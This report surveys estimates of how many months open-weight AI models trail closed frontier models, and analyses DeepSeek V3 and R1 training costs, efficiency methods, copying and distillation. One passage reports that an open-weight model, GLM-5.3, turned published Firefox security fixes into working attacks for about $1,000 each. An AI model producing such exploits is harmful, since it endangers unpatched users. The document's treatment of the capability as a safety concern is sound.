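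### The May 2026 estimate

In its next analysis, Epoch AI used a different procedure and found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date, so it grows daily until someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

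Epoch AI decided what was "significantly better" by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results and refitting the index. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous test. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

The measured lag also depends on where the count starts. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. That is just above OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of more than eight months, while counting from Gemini 3 Pro's gives five. Epoch AI counts from when a better model appears, which gives the shorter figure.

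This helps explain why Epoch AI reports a lag of about four months but compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. For most purposes, the stricter estimate of six months seems more useful.

The increase from three months to four also does not show that open-weight models were falling further behind, because the October interval already included four months and the two analyses covered different periods with different procedures. Both left out some recent models that had too few benchmark results for a score. In October, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which did not yet have a score, to improve on the updated R1. In the May table it scored slightly lower, 140.8 against 142.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, still had no score in that table.

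### Cybersecurity and other specific skills

The lag in a particular skill can differ from the overall lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. An Epoch AI benchmark tests whether models can reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

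AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested cyber skills separately and got a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in earlier internal tests.

A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The model succeeded for six releases.

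### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or accidentally include the questions in its training data. Either would raise its score more than its usefulness. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, therefore compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are wholly or partly private. It found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the other eight.

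The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. This produced about 110 usable data points. Some benchmarks lacked results for important models, so the analysts had to judge whether a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to include more data.

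The larger lag on private tests fits the suspicion that open-weight developers tune their models to known benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites similar evidence as a reason its own figure may be too low. But all three benchmarks that the analysts class as reasoning tests are private, so some of the extra lag could come from the difference in subject matter.

Other biases could make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' software may slightly reduce performance. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and this may have helped its models reach thresholds early. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score. These problems make the ten-month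 estimate uncertain, but the lag on unfamiliar tasks is still likely to be more than four months.

Benchmark scores can overstate the usefulness of closed models too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that Google's Gemini 3 had excellent scores but few people were using it for agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Epoch AI's second reason why its measured lag may be too short is that the leading laboratories do not always release their strongest models, and a public index cannot score a model without public results. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training, Llama 3.1 405B would have been about 23 months behind rather than 16. Open-weight developers also take time to release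 their models, so the true lag between laboratories exceeds the measured lag only by the difference between the two delays.

Lags also describe only gaps that have already closed. In early 2025, open-weight models could match a closed model from late 2024, but this did not show how long they would take to match the newest closed one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing, so a lag calculated from older models could badly underestimate the time needed to match them.

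### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the gap moves in cycles, opening when a leading laboratory finds a new way to improve its models and closing as others work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three periods and use different benchmarks for each, because developers stop caring about a test once models do well on it.

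Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to match the first closed model of each period has halved with each new period. In the early period, GPT-3.5 Turbo began 35.8 points ahead of Llama 2 70B on their combined score, and Llama 3.1 405B eventually closed that gap. The reasoning period began with o1-preview in September 2024. The original R1 came within 12.1 points of it, and the May 2025 version caught up after eight and a half months. In the current agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

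The cycles are plausible, but three periods are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on the starting model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the same agent benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, a much smaller improvement on eight and a half months. The LessWrong analysts also disagree about the previous period, counting the original R1 as having matched o1-preview on several tests after only 4.3 months.

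Other attempts to find a trend contradict each other. On the LessWrong benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was about three and a half months behind the first closed models to score higher. Because the choice of index can change one model's lag by six months, a trend based on a few dozen releases is not very reliable. According to Interconnects, the gap has held steady at about six months, even though the leading American laboratories have far greater resources.

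People may still prefer the leading model after another catches up on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues write that they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 did better on their benchmarks. They attribute this preference partly to the software Anthropic has built around its model and partly to the limits of the benchmarks.

### From data centres to home computers

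Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones need more memory than most home computers have. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which would fill about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, while a top graphics card for home computers has about 32 gigabytes. Most people who use the largest open-weight models therefore rely on a company to run them.

Smaller models take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier AI within a year. In the October 2025 ECI scores, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, matched the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after six months, and Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, came within half a point of it after nine. Both can fit on a single consumer card if the user stores the weights at reduced precision.

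These matches are based on benchmark scores, so a small model may still be less dependable in everyday work. But a programmer commenting on the LessWrong analysis, who had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, sometimes chose the smaller one because it needed close supervision, which made it easier to keep understanding the code.

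## DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost and how laboratories catch up

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. The figure is probably accurate, but it covers much less than the cost of catching up with the leading American laboratories. Many people mistook it for that cost after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1.

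### What the figure covers

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million cost by multiplying the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

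The $5.6 million total leaves out salaries, overheads, and "prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers change one part of a model to see what it contributes. The total would also leave out any earlier failed runs, although the report mentions none.

The costs left out of the $5.6 million figure are probably larger than the figure itself. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter essay, Ho shows that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

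Owning the chips is even more expensive. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm the number. At that average price, 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million. If the reports are right, the final run used about 0.6% of the hours that 50,000 chips can supply in a year.

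### Testing the figure

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can check the model's size from the released weights, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek on the number of training tokens.

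In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?*, a January 2025 post in the Epoch AI newsletter, Ege Erdil tested whether the reported GPU hours were plausible. An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. Given the reported hours, the run achieved about 23% of that maximum. That is a mediocre rate, and Erdil found it harder to explain why the run cost so much than why it cost so little.

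The likely reason is the time chips spend exchanging data. V3 sends each token to eight small networks in each of 58 layers, and most of those networks sit on different chips. Erdil's pessimistic estimate was that delivering the tokens alone would take more than 11 days of a 55-day run, and training needs several such transfers. DeepSeek reduced the delay by calculating while data was moving and by having networks on nearby chips process the same tokens. Erdil saw no evidence that the company had understated its costs.

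Other comparisons support the reported hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for V3, close to the reported number. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million hours for Apertus-70B, an open model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each of about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, Apertus needed about twice as many operations as V3, and it took about twice as many hours, though on different chips.

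### How V3 saved compute

Most of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Each of the 58 layers with this design contains 256 small networks, or "experts", and a router chooses eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. If V3 used all its parameters for every token, each token would take about 18 times as much compute.

This design works badly if the router keeps choosing the same experts, because the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router to make it more likely to choose rarely used experts. It also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, so the model could learn more from each passage.

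Another change, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes the model cheaper to run. A language model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has already processed, and this store grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's method keeps a compressed version, which saves memory but takes extra arithmetic. In DeepSeek's own experiments, this method also performed better than other ways of shrinking the store, though Erdil was unsure how far to trust those results.

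Erdil had described these changes two weeks earlier in *How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?* Many were not new. DeepSeek had introduced latent attention, for example, with V2 in 2024. Much of R1's success came from that earlier work, because reinforcement learning is more effective on a model that already gets some answers right.

### What R1 and V4 cost

To produce R1, DeepSeek had V3 write groups of answers to the same question and rewarded the better ones. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores answer i by comparing its reward r with the rewards for the whole group:

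A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. The older standard method needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the computing power a second model would need.

Erdil estimated that this stage cost about $1 million, before DeepSeek had published a figure. The company gave its own in September 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the main training took 512 H800 GPUs about 198 hours for a first version, R1-Zero, and 80 hours for R1 itself. Preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU hour.

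Erdil's estimate was more than three times too high. Erdil assumed, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that each training step used 65,536 answers, but the real number was 512. DeepSeek used about 5 million answers to train R1-Zero, roughly a hundredth of what Erdil had assumed. Since the cost was not a hundred times lower than the estimate, each answer must have taken far more chip time than Erdil expected.

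The $294,000 in the Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model* (2025) covers only turning V3 into R1, but the article compares it with the amounts usually associated with developing other models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this sum comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. Adding the $294,000 to the reported $5.6 million for V3 gives about $5.9 million, which still excludes research, including a trial of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model.

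Ho says many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10^25, so R1 may well have needed about a tenth of the compute.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give no GPU hours or cost, but they list 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger version, V4-Pro. The usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token puts its pre-training at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. At V3's cost per operation, that would be about $16 million, but V4 has a different design and may have been trained on different chips.

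Low prices are weak evidence of low training costs. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $60 for o1, and Erdil attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin. The gap was smaller for V4-Pro, for which DeepSeek charged $3.48 while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic charged $25, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether V3 broke the trend

V3 looks unusually efficient beside Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Llama's training used about 11 times as much compute, yet V3 scored 132.3 on the ECI, while Llama scored 128.1 or 129.7, depending on the version tested. If efficiency improves threefold each year, five months of progress would explain only a 1.6-fold difference in compute, and even a tenfold annual improvement would explain only a 2.6-fold difference.

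But Llama was not especially efficient for its time. Erdil notes that the smaller Llama 3 70B also took about twice V3's compute and performed much worse, because it lacked many of the methods DeepSeek used. Much of the elevenfold difference therefore reflects how far Meta had fallen behind.

Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and allowed another factor of two because V3 was the weaker model. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best", and that the novelty was that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected saving.

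The allowance for quality is the weakest part of this argument. On the ECI, V3 scored above the June 2024 version of Sonnet (130.0) and only slightly below the October version (133.6). Amodei says Sonnet was much better at real-world coding, which the index may not measure well. Without the extra factor of two for quality, the trend predicts a fourfold saving. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's saving was about 5.4-fold, slightly more than expected. Epoch AI's compute estimates suggest an eightfold saving. Either figure is unremarkable if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess.

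Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. But Erdil reached a similar conclusion, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. V3 was a large advance over earlier open-weight models, but probably not over what the leading closed laboratories could already do.

### Inventing methods and copying them

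DeepSeek's success raises the question of whether efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers three ways laboratories with less compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one.

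Having few chips might encourage a laboratory to invent. It has to use the chips well, and it can take more risks because it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO show that such laboratories can produce useful ideas.

Ho still expects the richer laboratories to invent more. They can afford more experiments and benefit more from innovations that depend on scale. They also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute.

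Copying lets a laboratory avoid some of the work of discovery. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, impressed biologists in late 2020, but its developers did not publish the full method until July 2021. By then a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from a general description of the design. It scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predictions match real structures, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, though this depends on a guess about how efficiently its chips ran.

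Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert described R1 as a true replication of o1. Ho had heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

Reasoning models may have been an unusually easy advance to copy. Amodei argued at the time that companies were still spending so little on reinforcement learning that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models if they already had a strong base model. He expected this to end as the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

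Ho doubts that copying can offset a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's large spending on experiments also suggests that they can't simply copy finished methods. The leaders can also copy their rivals, which is especially easy when those rivals publish papers and weights.

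### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Strictly, the student model is trained on the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. The term now also covers training on the teacher's written answers, which requires much less access.

DeepSeek used written answers to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. These are some of the results that Ho cites:

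| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost much more on the other tests. Ho finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. A compute saving measured on one benchmark may therefore not apply to a model's general ability.

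Evidence on how distillation affects broader ability is limited. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so Ho treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho tentatively infers from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills.

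Distillation requires relatively little text. The fine-tuning set in *DeepSeek-R1* has about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, while V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens if its alleged 10 million or more exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each.

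It is unclear how much DeepSeek has relied on rivals' models. DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper that its success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American. The Decoder found nothing in the V4 report to confirm the suspicion that DeepSeek distils from GPT or Claude. DeepSeek does distil from its own models. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them.

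Distillation has limits even when a laboratory can use it freely. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use. A model probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

Ho thinks distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times, while invention and copying do little to close the rest. Laboratories with much less compute therefore probably can't compete fully at the frontier. R1 is consistent with this, because OpenAI had announced o3, o1's successor, a month before DeepSeek matched o1. But Ho acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning models could change this conclusion. The compute gap might also shrink if Chinese companies rent or smuggle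 more chips, or if China learns to make better ones.

### Ideas, access and weights

A published idea gives other laboratories a way to build a capability, but they still have to build it. Anyone who read the V3 report could learn how DeepSeek balanced the load across its model's experts. To train a comparable model, they would also need trillions of tokens of good data, engineers who could make the method work, and perhaps two months on thousands of chips.

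Distillation transfers some of the capability itself, but the follower needs access to the teacher and a capable student model to train. The teacher's owner can restrict both. It can block suspicious accounts, reserve its best model for selected customers or hide the reasoning behind each answer, as OpenAI did with o1. Erdil suggests that R1 shows why a company would hide the reasoning, since a modest number of worked examples was enough to make a base model reason competently.

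A laboratory that downloads V3's released weights gets the model's whole capability at once, so it can skip the $5.3 million pre-training run and start where DeepSeek started when it built R1. DeepSeek's additional training for R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the two models' combined cost. Weights also make strict distillation possible, because whoever runs the model can see all its probabilities. The developer can't cut off access to copies that people have already downloaded. But V3's weights do not include its training data or the results of DeepSeek's failed experiments, so a laboratory that wants to train a better model from scratch still has much of the research to do.
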